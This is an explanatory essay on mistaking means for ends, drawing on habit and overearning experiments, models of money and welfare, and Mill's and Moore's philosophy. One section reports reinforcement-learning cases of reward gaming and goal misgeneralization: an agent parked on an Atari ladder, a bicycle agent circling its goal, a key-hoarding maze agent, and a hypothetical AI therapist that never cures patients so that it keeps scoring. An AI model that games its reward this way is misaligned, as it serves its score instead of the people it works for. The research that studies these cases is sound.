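Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to show that more practice makes people's habits stronger, and failed every time. In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. One group had six practice trials and the other had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that this wrist was safe. The extra practice didn't make students any more likely to keep protecting it.

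Two of the five experiments closely followed the earlier study with snacks. In the second, 51 people practised pressing keys for snacks for one day or three. The one-day group pressed about 2,100 times on average, and the three-day group about 11,400 times. After eating their fill of popcorn or M&Ms, the one-day group slowed by 1.1 presses a second for that snack and the three-day group by 1.65, so the people with more practice didn't respond any less to being full. But they were more likely to say that they had pressed without having to remember to.

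| Study | Who took part | What researchers changed | Did more practice produce stronger habits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricomi and colleagues, 2009 | 31 people in a brain scanner | They fed people one snack until they were full | Yes |
| de Wit and colleagues, foot pedals | 74 students | They disconnected the shock from one wrist | No |
| de Wit and colleagues, second study with snacks | 51 people | They fed people one snack until they were full | No |
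| Vázquez-Millán and colleagues | 107 students | They turned one reward into a loss of money | No |

Other groups have had mixed results. A study at several sites and another that used a scanner, as Tricomi's had, also failed to find an effect of longer practice. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) used a phone game that people could play in their daily lives, and found that longer training made them less responsive to a change in the reward. But the most engaged players, who got the most practice, were more likely to keep the reward in mind. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), by Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, reported that a different test, in which pressing prevents the reward, didn't reveal habits either.

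People may form habits as rats do but be better at overriding them. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point out that participants in some experiments act out of habit when they have to respond very fast, but respond to the value of the reward when they have more time. If that is right, habit would explain a slip made in a hurry much better than it would explain sixty years of saving.

Some people in these experiments keep pressing for the unwanted reward, even after little practice. Two research groups concluded that the task creates habits within a day. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think that many of these people still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later, or were pressing because they were bored. In their own experiment, which used a loss of money instead of a full stomach to make the outcome unwanted, 71 of the 107 students clearly changed their behaviour, including 40 of the 52 who had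 practised for three days but only 31 of the 55 who had practised for one. The students who changed least also tended to dislike the losing outcome less, and some had misunderstood the instructions. A miser who seems to act without a purpose may likewise have one that the observer hasn't thought of.

### Why a habit is not yet a desire

Even a rat that presses a lever for food it dislikes doesn't necessarily want to press the lever. It may be acting from habit, which connects a situation with a movement. A desire is for something, so it leads people to find new ways of getting that thing when the old way fails. A man who has moved house might absent-mindedly drive to his old address after work, but if the road is closed, he will remember where he lives instead of looking for a detour. A miser who finds his coins missing will search the whole house because he wants them.

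Habits also tend to depend on the setting where people learned them. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, people who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there. In a meeting room, the habit made no difference. Someone who loved popcorn for itself would presumably want it in both places, though perhaps not stale.

Habit can therefore explain why someone sets aside half his wages every payday without thinking, but not why a miser feels pain when he pays the roofer. The miser isn't acting automatically then, since he has interrupted his routine to spend.

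### Working for points

Christopher Hsee, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, studied what happens when people's work earns them a medium instead of the reward itself. *Medium maximization* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2003) defines a medium as a token, such as points or money, that has no value in itself but that people can trade for something they want.

AcaWiki's *Medium maximization* describes one of the experiments. Some students chose between working six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task, which also offered the flavor most people prefer. Other students chose between earning 60 points in six minutes and 100 points in seven. They knew that 50 to 99 points would get them vanilla and 100 would get them pistachio. More than half of them chose the longer task. The points had no other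 use, so some of these students probably worked longer for ice cream they liked less.

Hsee and colleagues explain this as an illusion of advantage, in which 100 points look much better than 60 even if the ice cream they buy isn't. They found that a medium can create two other illusions. It can make an uncertain reward seem certain, as when a job always earns 100 points but the points buy only a lottery ticket. It can also hide diminishing returns. Suppose each hour of work earns 10 points, and the first 10 points buy four cinema tickets, the next 10 buy two and the next 10 buy one. The third hour looks as productive as the first, but it earns one ticket instead of four.

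These results show that people focus on a medium when they should be thinking about what it will get them, but not that anyone wanted points for their own sake. The students who earned 100 points traded them for ice cream. A conclusion learned earlier is enough to explain their choice. More points or more money usually do buy something better, and a person who has learned this may not check whether it is true today.

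Some of the students may also have sensibly treated the points as a sign of quality. If a shop charges 100 points for pistachio and only 50 for vanilla, a customer might infer that the pistachio is better. The students without points had no such clue. A student who knew that she preferred vanilla would still be mistaken to choose pistachio for this reason, but her mistake would be about the ice cream rather than the value of points.

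### More chocolate than anyone could eat

Ten years later, Hsee and three colleagues studied people who earn more than they can use. In real life it is hard to say whether someone has earned too much, because she may be saving for retirement or her children. So they designed the experiment in *Overearning* (2013) to remove these reasons.

According to the researchers' description, quoted in Bownds (2013), each person sat alone at a computer with a headset on and went through two five-minute phases. In the first, people could listen to pleasant piano music or press a key to hear a noise like someone sawing wood (Chicago Booth Review, *Why You're Working Too Hard*, 2013). High earners got a chocolate for every 20 noises, and low earners got one for every 120. In the second phase they could eat the chocolates, but they already knew they couldn't take any away.

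The high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3. The low earners earned 2.5. Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports that a separate group who read about the experiment thought that the best number to have would be about four.

On average, high earners listened to about 214 noises and earned 10.7 chocolates, but they ate only 4.3, which they could have earned with about 86 noises. Low earners listened to about 300 noises, or 1.4 times as many as the high earners. If both groups had wanted the same number of chocolates and stopped when they had them, the low earners would have listened to six times as many. Hsee and colleagues conclude that people worked until they were tired rather than until they had enough, which they call mindless accumulation.

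The result has other possible explanations. The high earners couldn't be sure how much chocolate they would want a few minutes later, and may have thought a spare chocolate was worth listening to 20 noises. They may have wanted to do well at what looked like a test, or have been bored with the music.

Two further experiments make these readings less likely, though they don't rule them out. In one, people earned jokes that they then had to read within three minutes, so anyone with too many jokes didn't have time to enjoy them. The ideal number was about 6.6. People earned 11.3 on average, but those first asked how many they wanted earned only 6.9, and were happier at the end. If the extra jokes had been a sensible precaution, asking this question should not have made so much difference.

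In the other experiment, some people learned after earning 12 chocolates that they couldn't earn any more. They could still listen to the noise, but they listened to less of it than the others did and reported being happier. They evidently didn't enjoy the work. Someone trying to impress the researchers might have stopped then too, since there was no longer a score to improve.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the ice cream or chocolate experiment, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. In a blog post titled *overearning another reason not to believe everything you read in the newspapers*, the consultancy Aubrey Daniels complains that journalists drew conclusions about working life from a narrow laboratory task. Hsee told Chicago Booth Review that he wasn't claiming the result applied directly to real life, and that he hoped others would test it in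 the field.

The people with too much chocolate resemble the woman in the cold house more than the miser. They left behind most of what they had earned, apparently without regret, so they can't have cared much about having it; they just hadn't decided when to stop.

### Tool and drug

All these explanations assume that people want money first for what it buys. The psychologists Stephen Lea and Paul Webley questioned this in their 2006 article *Money as tool, money as drug*. They asked how something with no biological importance could become such a strong motive, and gave two possible answers.

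Lea and Webley discuss two explanations of why people want money. One is that it works like a tool, which people want only because they can exchange it for food, shelter and other things that matter to them biologically. The other is that it works like a drug. Nicotine is attractive because it acts on parts of the brain that evolved to respond to something else, but it gives the smoker none of the benefits that those responses evolved to secure. Money may similarly appeal to instincts that evolved for other purposes, though Lea and Webley don't think that everyone who wants it is an addict. They suggest that these instincts include one for trading, which grew out of exchanging favours, and the enjoyment of playing with objects.

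They concluded that a tool theory explains much of how people treat money, and that the drug theory can explain the rest. For example, a man who enjoys sorting his coins by date isn't getting that pleasure from anything he could buy with them. He might have enjoyed it as a child, before he understood prices.

If he came to love coins that way, the means never turned into an end, because money appealed to him directly from the beginning. This would help explain why people become attached to money more readily than to timber or medicine, which few people enjoy counting. But almost any odd behaviour with money could be evidence for some instinct or other. The drug theory would be easier to test if it predicted which people will love money and in what form. An instinct for playing with objects, for instance, should make coins more attractive than a balance on a screen, but plenty of people seem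 very attached to the balance.

### If the money became worthless

We could tell some of these explanations apart by asking what a miser would do if the government cancelled the banknotes under his bed and he understood that nobody would ever accept them again.

| Explanation | What he does with the cancelled notes |
|---|---|
| Association (Gay and Hartley) | He goes on enjoying them for a while, although he knows they are worthless |
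| Anticipation (Hume) | He loses interest as soon as he believes the news |
| A stored conclusion | He goes on saving them until he asks himself what they are for |
| Habit | He puts new notes under the bed without thinking, but doesn't miss them if someone takes them away |
| Money as drug (Lea and Webley) | He enjoys them as long as he likes counting and handling them |

Hume makes the strictest prediction, since he says that riches affect our passions only as a power to acquire what pleases. If the miser still counts his cancelled notes with delight every evening, Hume is wrong about him. Gay and Hartley, who explain the delight by association, can allow for it but would expect it to fade, because the notes no longer come with anything pleasant. But Hume's miser hadn't spent anything for forty years, and his delight hadn't faded. Gay and Hartley would have to say that the thought of buying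 things maintained the association, in which case it might not last long after the notes became worthless.

The explanations also suit different forms of the mistake. Association explains the miser who loves his coins without any false belief about them, because it can change what pleases him without changing what he believes. The drug theory explains him too. A stored conclusion explains him poorly, since he remembers the reason for wanting coins and it makes no difference to him.

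By contrast, a man may have got his belief in wealth from his parents but have no love of money. He learned that wealth is good without learning why, as Musashi's pupil might learn to parry, and he can go on believing it without taking any pleasure in money.

A stored conclusion, perhaps with some help from habit, also best explains the woman in the cold house. Asking what her money was for would have done little, because she always had an answer. The experiment with jokes suggests that it might have helped to ask how much she expected to need, because she might then have worked out a figure and found that she had passed it years ago. The same question might not help the miser, who could answer it correctly and still lie awake after paying the roofer.

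## What is lost when a means is treated as an end?

People in Hsee's experiment who earned too many chocolates lost a few minutes of piano music, while the woman in the cold house has lost decades of comfort. How much people lose depends on how strong the mistake is, but also on whether they can keep putting off what the means was for.

### Too many hours at work

Suppose a man has 12 hours a day to divide between earning money and free time. If he works *h* hours, he has 12 − h hours left in which to enjoy what he earns, and his welfare is

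h(12 − h)

He gets nothing from money without time to enjoy it, or from free time without money. He does best by working 6 hours, which gives him a welfare of 36.

Now suppose he also wants money for itself, and gives each hour's pay an extra weight of *w*. He will choose the hours that maximise

h(12 − h) + wh

which means working 6 + w/2 hours. His welfare is still h(12 − h), on the assumption that the extra weight describes what he wants and not what does him any good. If he gets real pleasure from having money, he loses less than these figures suggest.

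| Weight on money for itself | Hours of work | Welfare | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 35 | 1 |
| 6 | 9 | 27 | 9 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 36 |

The loss is w²/4, so doubling the weight makes it four times as large. A mild love of money does him very little harm. When he works a seventh hour, the extra pay almost makes up for the lost free time, and he is only 1 unit worse off. The twelfth hour makes him another 11 units worse off, because it takes away the last of the time in which he could have enjoyed the pay from the other eleven.

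### A reserve that nobody spends

A much smaller error can be ruinous if people can postpone what they really want. Suppose a woman has a reserve of money that she can spend only once, for 1 unit of welfare. She gives herself a credit of 0.02 for every period in which she holds it, although holding it does nothing for her. She also discounts the future slightly, so that a benefit in the next period counts for 0.99 of the same benefit now. Holding the reserve for ever then scores

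0.02 + 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.99² + … = 0.02 / 0.01 = 2

Spending it now scores only 1, so she holds it. She faces the same choice in every later period and makes the same decision, so she never spends it and her true welfare is 0. If the credit were 0.005, holding for ever would score only 0.5, so she would spend the reserve at once and lose nothing.

Spending is worth 1 to her today, but spending next period is worth only 0.99 to her now, so the threshold is a credit of 0.01. Raising the credit from 0.009 to 0.011 takes her from losing nothing to losing everything.

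The man with 12 hours can't lose everything through such a small error. He still has some free time this evening unless his love of money is very strong. The woman has to choose between a benefit she can have once and a credit she can collect again and again. Even a tiny credit outweighs the benefit if she expects to collect it often enough.

She may also never notice a large loss, since each delay removes only 1 per cent of the remaining benefit. After 69 periods of delay, half of the original benefit is gone.

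Patience makes this worse. If a benefit next period counted for only 0.9 of the same benefit today, she would lose 0.1 each time she waited, and a credit of 0.02 would not be enough to make her wait. If it counted for 0.999, a credit of 0.002 would be enough to stop her from ever spending. People who care about the distant future are usually good at saving, but a small mistake about what saving is for can harm them more than it would harm an impatient person.

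A deadline limits the loss. If she had to spend the reserve within 50 periods, she would wait until the last moment, but the benefit would still be worth about 0.61 to her today. Carroll's tailor, who kept doubling the professor's bill, needed a deadline for much the same reason.

### Stuck at the top of a ladder

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies this problem in reinforcement learning, which trains a computer program by giving it numerical rewards for its actions. The paper examines how bad the outcomes are when the rewards mix up what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means.

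Their example has three situations:

- In the common state, the program gets a reward of 0.
- At the instrumental goal, it gets a reward of −1.
- At the terminal goal, it gets a large reward, *M*.

At each step the program can stay or try to move on. From the common state, it reaches the instrumental goal only with a small probability, ε. From the instrumental goal, a move always takes it to the terminal goal, and then it returns to the common state. It must therefore wait a long time and take a small penalty each time it earns *M*.

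Suppose that *M* is 100 and ε is 1 in 100. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 a step. Suppose the designers then mistakenly give a reward of 5 for being at the instrumental goal. A full round would score about 1.03 a step, but staying at the instrumental goal would score 5 a step, so a program that maximises its score will stay there forever. Under the true rewards, it earns −1 a step, the worst possible result.

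A reward of 5 may seem like a large error, but a much smaller one has the same effect. Marklund and colleagues distinguish the reward a situation brings at once from its value, which depends on the rewards that can be expected to follow. The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, because it is one step away from 100. With the same figures for *M* and ε, and measuring value from the common state, we get:

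| | Reward | Value | 97% reward and 3% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

If the designers use the mixture in the last column, staying at the instrumental goal scores 1.9 per step and going round scores about 1. Mixing in 3 per cent of the value is therefore enough to produce the worst result. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, produces this result if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough.

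They identify two conditions that make the loss severe. High-reward situations must be hard to return to, and the program must be able to stay easily in others that have high value but low reward. The woman's reserve meets both, since she can spend it only once but can hold it as long as she likes. The case of the man who works too long doesn't meet the first, because he can enjoy some free time every day.

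The proof covers only the example with three situations, but Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise more widely. They point to a 2018 study in which Ibarz and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games using rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Getting the key completes the level and ends the game, so the player can earn nothing more. The program climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

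Rewarding a means can also be useful, because a program rewarded only at the very end may take a long time to learn anything. The difficulty is to avoid making the means worth repeating. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, and it learned to ride in circles around the goal. If they had deducted as much for moving away as they gave for moving closer, circling would have earned nothing. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to add rewards for progress without changing which behaviour scores best.

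### Learning what people want from what they choose

Designers could avoid the mistake if they knew the true rewards, but they often have to infer them from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues imagine that Alice, who has an AI assistant, chooses vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she likes vegetables better or dislikes them and eats them for her health. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for a healthier kind of ice cream if she is only thinking of her health.

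In a common method, described by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, people compare two short stretches of behaviour and pick the better one. The method assumes that they consider only the rewards within each stretch, but people also look ahead. Someone who sees one player finish next to a key and another finish at the bottom of a ladder will probably prefer the first player's position because of what he can do next. A program that uses this method will then assign a reward to standing next to keys.

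Marklund and colleagues work out how far this can go. They suppose that people judge each stretch by its rewards plus the value of the situation in which it ends. If every comparison is between two single steps from the same starting point, and there are enough comparisons to link all the situations, then with unlimited data the learned rewards match the values exactly, apart from a constant. Nothing in them separates what people want for itself from what they want as a means. In the example with three situations, this leads to the worst result whenever

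M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

When ε is 1 in 100, *M* has to be only slightly more than 1. Comparing longer stretches produces a mixture of reward and value, which can still cause the damage.

The paper's practical example is an imaginary AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, who may feel driven to wash their hands over and over. Human therapists ask such patients to resist for a minute at first, then for longer and longer. A program that learned from therapists' choices might give a high score to each short period of resistance. Once a patient recovered, the sessions would end and so would the scoring. The program could therefore do best by asking for one minute of resistance, session after session, and never curing anyone. Marklund and colleagues accept that a company would notice and correct this, but they worry that the program would then get stuck on some other step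 towards a cure.

Alice and the therapists know what they are doing, and a mistake occurs only when someone else infers their values from their choices. Children may make the same inference. A boy who sees his parents give up every holiday to save money can't tell whether they love money or are afraid of losing their jobs, so he may pick up a belief in wealth that they never held.

### More keys than chests

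A program can also come to pursue a means as an end even when the rewards are correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early demonstration with a simple video game, based on a suggestion by Matthew Barnett. The program moves through a maze containing keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns a reward.

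During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. Langosco and colleagues then tested the program in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

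In most of these tests the program lost only time, because it still opened the chests eventually. It lost more when it spent the rest of the game on the keys in the corner. Langosco and colleagues describe it as learning to collect as many keys as possible and sometimes visit chests, but they allow that other descriptions could fit its behaviour.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of the same game to compare two goals, one that rewards only chests and one that also rewards keys. The two goals lead to much the same behaviour in most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, but in most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, the goal that rewards keys leads to long detours. As with the two men who gave their sisters penicillin, the difference between the goals showed only when circumstances changed.

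### Do people who care more about money fare worse?

Psychologists have studied a related question by comparing people's well-being with how materialistic they are. *The Relationship Between Materialism and Personal Well-Being* (Dittmar, Bond and colleagues, 2014) combines results from 259 samples. It defines materialism as a lasting commitment to acquiring money and possessions that convey status.

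On average, more materialistic people had lower well-being. The correlation was −0.15, or −0.19 after correcting for the questionnaires' unreliability, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means that well-being falls in a straight line as materialism rises. If both follow a bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of −0.15 means that about 45 in every 100 people in the more materialistic half are also in the happier half, compared with about 55 in the less materialistic half.

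| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All measures combined | −0.15 |
| Questionnaires about money alone | −0.08 to −0.11 |
| Broader questionnaires on materialistic values and beliefs | −0.19 |
| Materialism and life satisfaction | −0.13 |
| Materialism and negative views of oneself | −0.28 |
| Materialism and compulsive buying | −0.44 |

The strongest relationship, with compulsive buying, is also the least surprising, since both involve an interest in buying things. It provides little evidence about misers, who hardly buy anything.

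These questionnaires don't ask people whether they want money for its own sake. Some ask whether people would be happier if they could afford more things, which treats money as a means. Others ask whether money is a symbol of success, which treats it as a sign of something else. A miser who hates luxury could get a low score on many of the questions. The scale that seems to describe him best asks whether people dislike lending things and worry that others will take their possessions. Its relationship with well-being was the most negative of any measure of materialism, at about −0.28, but only three samples used it.

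Materialism had a correlation of −0.16 with well-being when questionnaires measured how important money was compared with other goals, such as friendship. This was twice as strong as when they measured the importance of money by itself. Dittmar and colleagues suggest that materialism may crowd out goals that do more for well-being, as when the man who works too long loses his free time. But a person can also score high on the comparison because he cares very little about friends, whatever he thinks of money, and that could be enough to make him unhappy.

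Materialistic people might also be unhappy just because they can't afford what they want. If so, the link between materialism and unhappiness should be weaker among the rich. Dittmar and colleagues found that income made no difference to the link, which counts against this explanation. But they warn that studies of materialism have hardly ever included multimillionaires or homeless people.

It is harder to tell whether materialism causes unhappiness or unhappiness causes materialism. In experiments that Dittmar and colleagues cite, people placed more importance on material goals after researchers made them think about their own death or feel economically insecure. Growing up poor may therefore make someone both anxious and materialistic. There is also some evidence that materialism causes unhappiness. In another experiment they cite, women looked at advertisements that showed models with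 expensive goods. Afterwards, the materialistic women reported a larger gap than the others between who they were and who they wanted to be.

More recent work has extended the question to relationships. In *Breaking the Loop*, Moldes, Zaleśkiewicz and Gąsiorowska (2025) combined the results of 72 surveys and experiments, which had 44,376 participants in total. They found a correlation of −0.18 between materialism and social well-being, which includes having good relationships and feeling supported. As their title implies, they think the effects run both ways. A lonely man might turn to possessions for comfort, spend less time with other people as a result, and become lonelier.

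If that is right, materialism does some harm, but less than the correlation suggests, because part of the correlation comes from harm that loneliness had already done. Experiments can separate the two directions of causation, but they usually last minutes or hours, and looking at a few advertisements may affect people very differently from spending thirty years getting rich.

### Does more money make people happier?

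A person could value money too highly and still be better off for having it. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth reported that it kept rising well beyond that. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. For that data, 33,391 employed adults had used their phones to report how they felt several times a day.

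Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, found that happiness stopped rising at an income of about $100,000 only for the least happy 15 to 20 per cent of people. They suggest that more money does little to relieve the miseries that remain at that income, such as bereavement or depression. For most other people happiness kept rising, and for the happiest it rose faster above $100,000 than below it.

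The earlier study had missed this because it used yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had felt happy for much of the previous day. Most people with good incomes said yes, so their answers could not show who was happier. Killingsworth and colleagues compare this to a dementia test. Nearly all healthy people get full marks, so the test can identify confusion but can't rank people without it.

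Happiness and income are also only weakly related. The correlation between happiness and the logarithm of income was 0.09, and the typical person with a household income of $250,000 was only about five points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the typical person with $15,000. That is a little over one point each time income doubles, so an increase from $15,000 to $30,000 would be associated with about the same gain as an increase from $120,000 to $240,000, which takes eight times as much money.

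Whether this is a small effect depends partly on what we compare it with. Killingsworth and colleagues mention that having four times the income made less than a third as much difference as a headache. In a public dispute in 2026, the writer Cassie Pritchard took this as evidence that income matters little. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that rich people are rich every day, so we should compare wealth with a daily headache. His comparison is fairer, and it makes the effect look worth having. But income still accounts for less than 1 per cent of the differences in happiness between people.

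There is less research on the very rich. Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compared two groups of wealthy people with people across a wide range of incomes and found that the wealthy were happier. According to The Hill, they were clearly happier than even people who earned more than $500,000 a year, but the paper doesn't address whether the money was the cause.

Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues surveyed more than four thousand millionaires in two samples. Richer millionaires were happier than poorer ones only above about $8 million in one sample and $10 million in the other, and the differences were modest. Millionaires who had earned their money were somewhat happier than those who had inherited the same amount. Inherited money buys as much as earned money, so purchasing power doesn't explain this difference. People who earn a fortune may see it as a sign that they have done something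 well, or they may have been more cheerful and energetic to begin with.

Economists have asked the same question about countries since the 1970s, when Richard Easterlin noticed that Americans had become much richer without becoming clearly more satisfied with their lives. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling (2026), in *Economic development and emotional well-being*, used surveys conducted in 33 European countries between 2006 and 2023, which asked people how often they had felt happy or sad in the past week. They found that people tended to feel better in richer countries, and also when their own country was richer than usual. This doesn't establish that growth was the cause, because richer countries differ from poorer ones in many other ways.

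### A good means is still a means

The research on income concerns how well money works as a means. If happiness had stopped rising at $75,000, people who earned more to be happier would have been wrong about what money can do, but they would still have wanted it as a means. If happiness rises with every extra dollar, money is like a medicine that keeps working at higher doses, but that doesn't make money good in itself. Alexander, who thinks wealth matters a great deal, calls it "crystallized optionality". He means that it lets people choose between more ways of living, which is a reason to want it as a means.

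In Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, Killingsworth says that the continued rise in average happiness with income counts against the worry "that we're not chasing what really makes us happy". It does suggest that high earners gain something from their effort. But an average doesn't show that any particular person is earning the right amount, or ever spends what he earns. The woman in the cold house could have been one of the high earners in Killingsworth's data.

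Having money may also make people happier while wanting it too much makes them less happy. Suppose two men each have 12 hours to divide between work and free time. One earns twice as much an hour, which doubles his welfare for any number of hours worked. The lower-paid man has no special love of money, works 6 hours and has a welfare of 36. The better-paid man loves money, works 9 hours and has a welfare of 54. A researcher who surveyed them both would correctly find that the richer man was happier. But unless she also asked about his hours, she would not discover that he could have had a welfare of 72 by working only 6.

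## Can a means rightly become an end?

The better-paid man who worked nine hours a day because he loved money may have enjoyed having it, as other people enjoy music. If so, it is less obvious that he made a mistake. Mill argues in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that people can come to want money as part of their happiness, and that life would have far fewer sources of happiness if means never became ends in this way.

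### Money as part of happiness

Mill wanted to show that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. By happiness he meant pleasure and the absence of pain. His argument in the fourth chapter goes as follows:

1. The only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, just as the only proof that something is visible is that people see it.
2. Each person desires their own happiness, so happiness is a good.
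3. For happiness to be the only good, people must desire nothing else. Yet some people plainly desire virtue for itself.
4. Happiness has many ingredients, such as music and health. People desire each of these for itself, and not just because it adds to a total.
5. Something that began as a means can become an ingredient of happiness. Money has done so for some people, and virtue for others.
6. People who want virtue or money for itself therefore want it as part of their happiness, and nobody desires anything except happiness and the means to it.

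Money is Mill's clearest example of the fifth step. He says that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. But people often want to have money more than they want to use it, and this desire can keep growing while they lose interest in the things money would buy. Power and fame become ends in the same way, though Mill thinks they also give some pleasure of their own from the start, which money doesn't.

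Mill explains the change by association, as Gay and Hartley had. He thinks we are lucky that it happens, because people are born with few pleasures, and the ones they acquire can last longer, fill more of their lives and even be more intense. Suppose a woman learned to read to get an office job, and now reads novels every evening. It would be odd to tell her that she has confused a means with an end.

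Mill says that having money makes the money-lover happy, or that he "thinks he would be made" happy by it. The difference doesn't matter for Mill's proof, which is about what people desire. But a man who longs for a million pounds and is bored a week after getting it was wrong about what would make him happy. Mill's argument can defend only the people who actually enjoy what they have.

### Moore's objection

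Moore (1903), in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica*, thought Mill's argument was nonsense. If happiness is pleasure and the absence of pain, a part of happiness must be part of a feeling, and a miser's coins can't be part of a feeling. Moore thought that if we can't tell the coins from the feeling, we may as well say that a cab-horse is indistinguishable from St Paul's Cathedral.

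A defender of Mill can reply that by part of happiness he means part of a happy life. Mill calls happiness "a concrete whole", and we accept that music can be part of a person's happiness even though the orchestra is outside her mind. A happy life contains people, activities and possessions as well as feelings, so the miser's coins could be part of his life as the orchestra is part of hers.

This makes sense of Mill's words but conflicts with his theory. If music and money are desirable for themselves and neither is a feeling, then pleasure isn't the only thing desirable as an end. To keep the theory, he would have to say that the ingredient of happiness is the pleasure of having the coins. He probably does mean this, since he also calls such things "sources of happiness" and says that people who want virtue for its own sake want it because it pleases them to be aware of having it or pains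 them to be aware of lacking it. But a source of pleasure is a means to pleasure. The coins used to please the miser by buying him dinners and now please him directly, so on this reading they have never stopped being a means.

Even so, part of Mill's point still holds. The miser now gets pleasure from his money without spending any of it, and anyone who thinks pleasure is good has to count this as a benefit to the miser.

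Moore's more damaging objection is that Mill confuses what people desire with what is desirable. The miser shows that people can desire money as an end, which nobody doubted. To conclude that money can be desirable as an end, Mill relies on his first step, which makes a poor comparison between the desirable and the visible. People can see only what is visible, but they can easily desire something that isn't worth desiring. Examples of people for whom a means has become an end are therefore not enough to show that it can rightly become one.

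### Why the love of virtue is better

On Mill's account, people at first wanted virtue and money only for what they led to, and both became ends by the same process. He still thinks the love of virtue is much better because of its effects on other people. The love of money, power or fame can make a man harmful to those around him, while nothing makes him such a blessing to them as loving virtue for itself. Mill would therefore tolerate and even approve of the love of money until it does more harm than good to the general happiness, but he sets no such limit on the love of virtue.

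Mill also thinks people must value virtue as an end for it to be effective as a means. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because honesty brings customers back has no reason to be honest with a tourist who is leaving tomorrow. If she loves honesty for itself, she will give the tourist the right change too. He says people's minds are in the right state only if they love virtue even when it doesn't have its usual good effects.

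Loving money for itself tends to make a person's money less useful, unlike loving honesty, which tends to make a person more honest. Money helps people only when someone spends it, and a man who loves it for itself is reluctant to spend it. There are exceptions at the scale of whole countries, which Keynes thought had become richer through the capital that the love of money had built up.

This is a good reason to encourage people to love virtue, but it shows only that loving virtue is useful, not that virtue deserves to be loved for itself. Mill accepts a similar point about habit. He wants people to do right from settled habit so that others can rely on them. But he calls that state of the will a means to good, and adds that habit gives us no reason to presume that its results are good in themselves.

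### Frying pans and a pen

Two later philosophers defend the change from means to end without appealing to pleasure. Korsgaard separates the way we value a thing from the source of its value. She thinks that people can value a useful thing partly for its own sake, on condition that it is useful. Her examples are mink coats, handsome china and beautifully enamelled frying pans. Tucker's *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* quotes her observation that people who want a mink coat won't accept a plastic parka instead, even if the parka would keep them warmer. They may put the coat on a list of things they have always wanted, along with travel and peace of mind. Yet if human beings didn't feel the cold, nobody would have thought about coats.

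A cook who loves her enamelled frying pan wouldn't swap it for an ugly one that fries just as well, so she values it for more than frying. But she might care much less about it if it had never been good for cooking.

Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, suggests that a thing's value as an end may depend partly on its value as a means. (He calls value as an end "intrinsic", which Korsgaard would not.) The pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation has already served its purpose. Kagan thinks that if it now has value for its own sake, most or all of that value comes from the good it once helped bring about, and that destroying the pen would make the world worse.

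These examples make a better case than Mill's miser does that a means can rightly become an end, because nobody in them has forgotten anything or made a mistake. The curator who guards the pen, for example, knows why it matters.

### Tucker's reply

Tucker denies that the pen is good for its own sake at all. His main argument is short:

1. If the pen is good for its own sake, this is because it was useful.
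2. It was useful because it helped to bring about something else that was good, namely emancipation.
3. If the pen is good for its own sake, then, this is because something else is good.

But on one common account, a thing is good for its own sake only if its goodness doesn't depend on the goodness of anything else. The pen fails this condition, and so does the mink coat, which owes part of its value to the value of keeping warm. Tucker argues that the examples fail for much the same reason on two other accounts, one about what it is fitting to care about and the other about what adds directly to the value of the world. He makes the same case against Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. If she had been a villain, the dress would not have the value her admirers see in it.

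Tucker thinks such things have sentimental value, by which he doesn't mean that their value is unimportant or mawkish. An old trophy or a letter from a friend can stir our feelings because of its connection with us, even if it brings about nothing worth having. But this is value for a particular person, and he thinks anything good as an end must be good from everyone's point of view. He also accuses his opponents of inferring too readily how valuable a thing is from how people value it. Some people love what others hate, so that inference would make the same thing both good and bad as an end.

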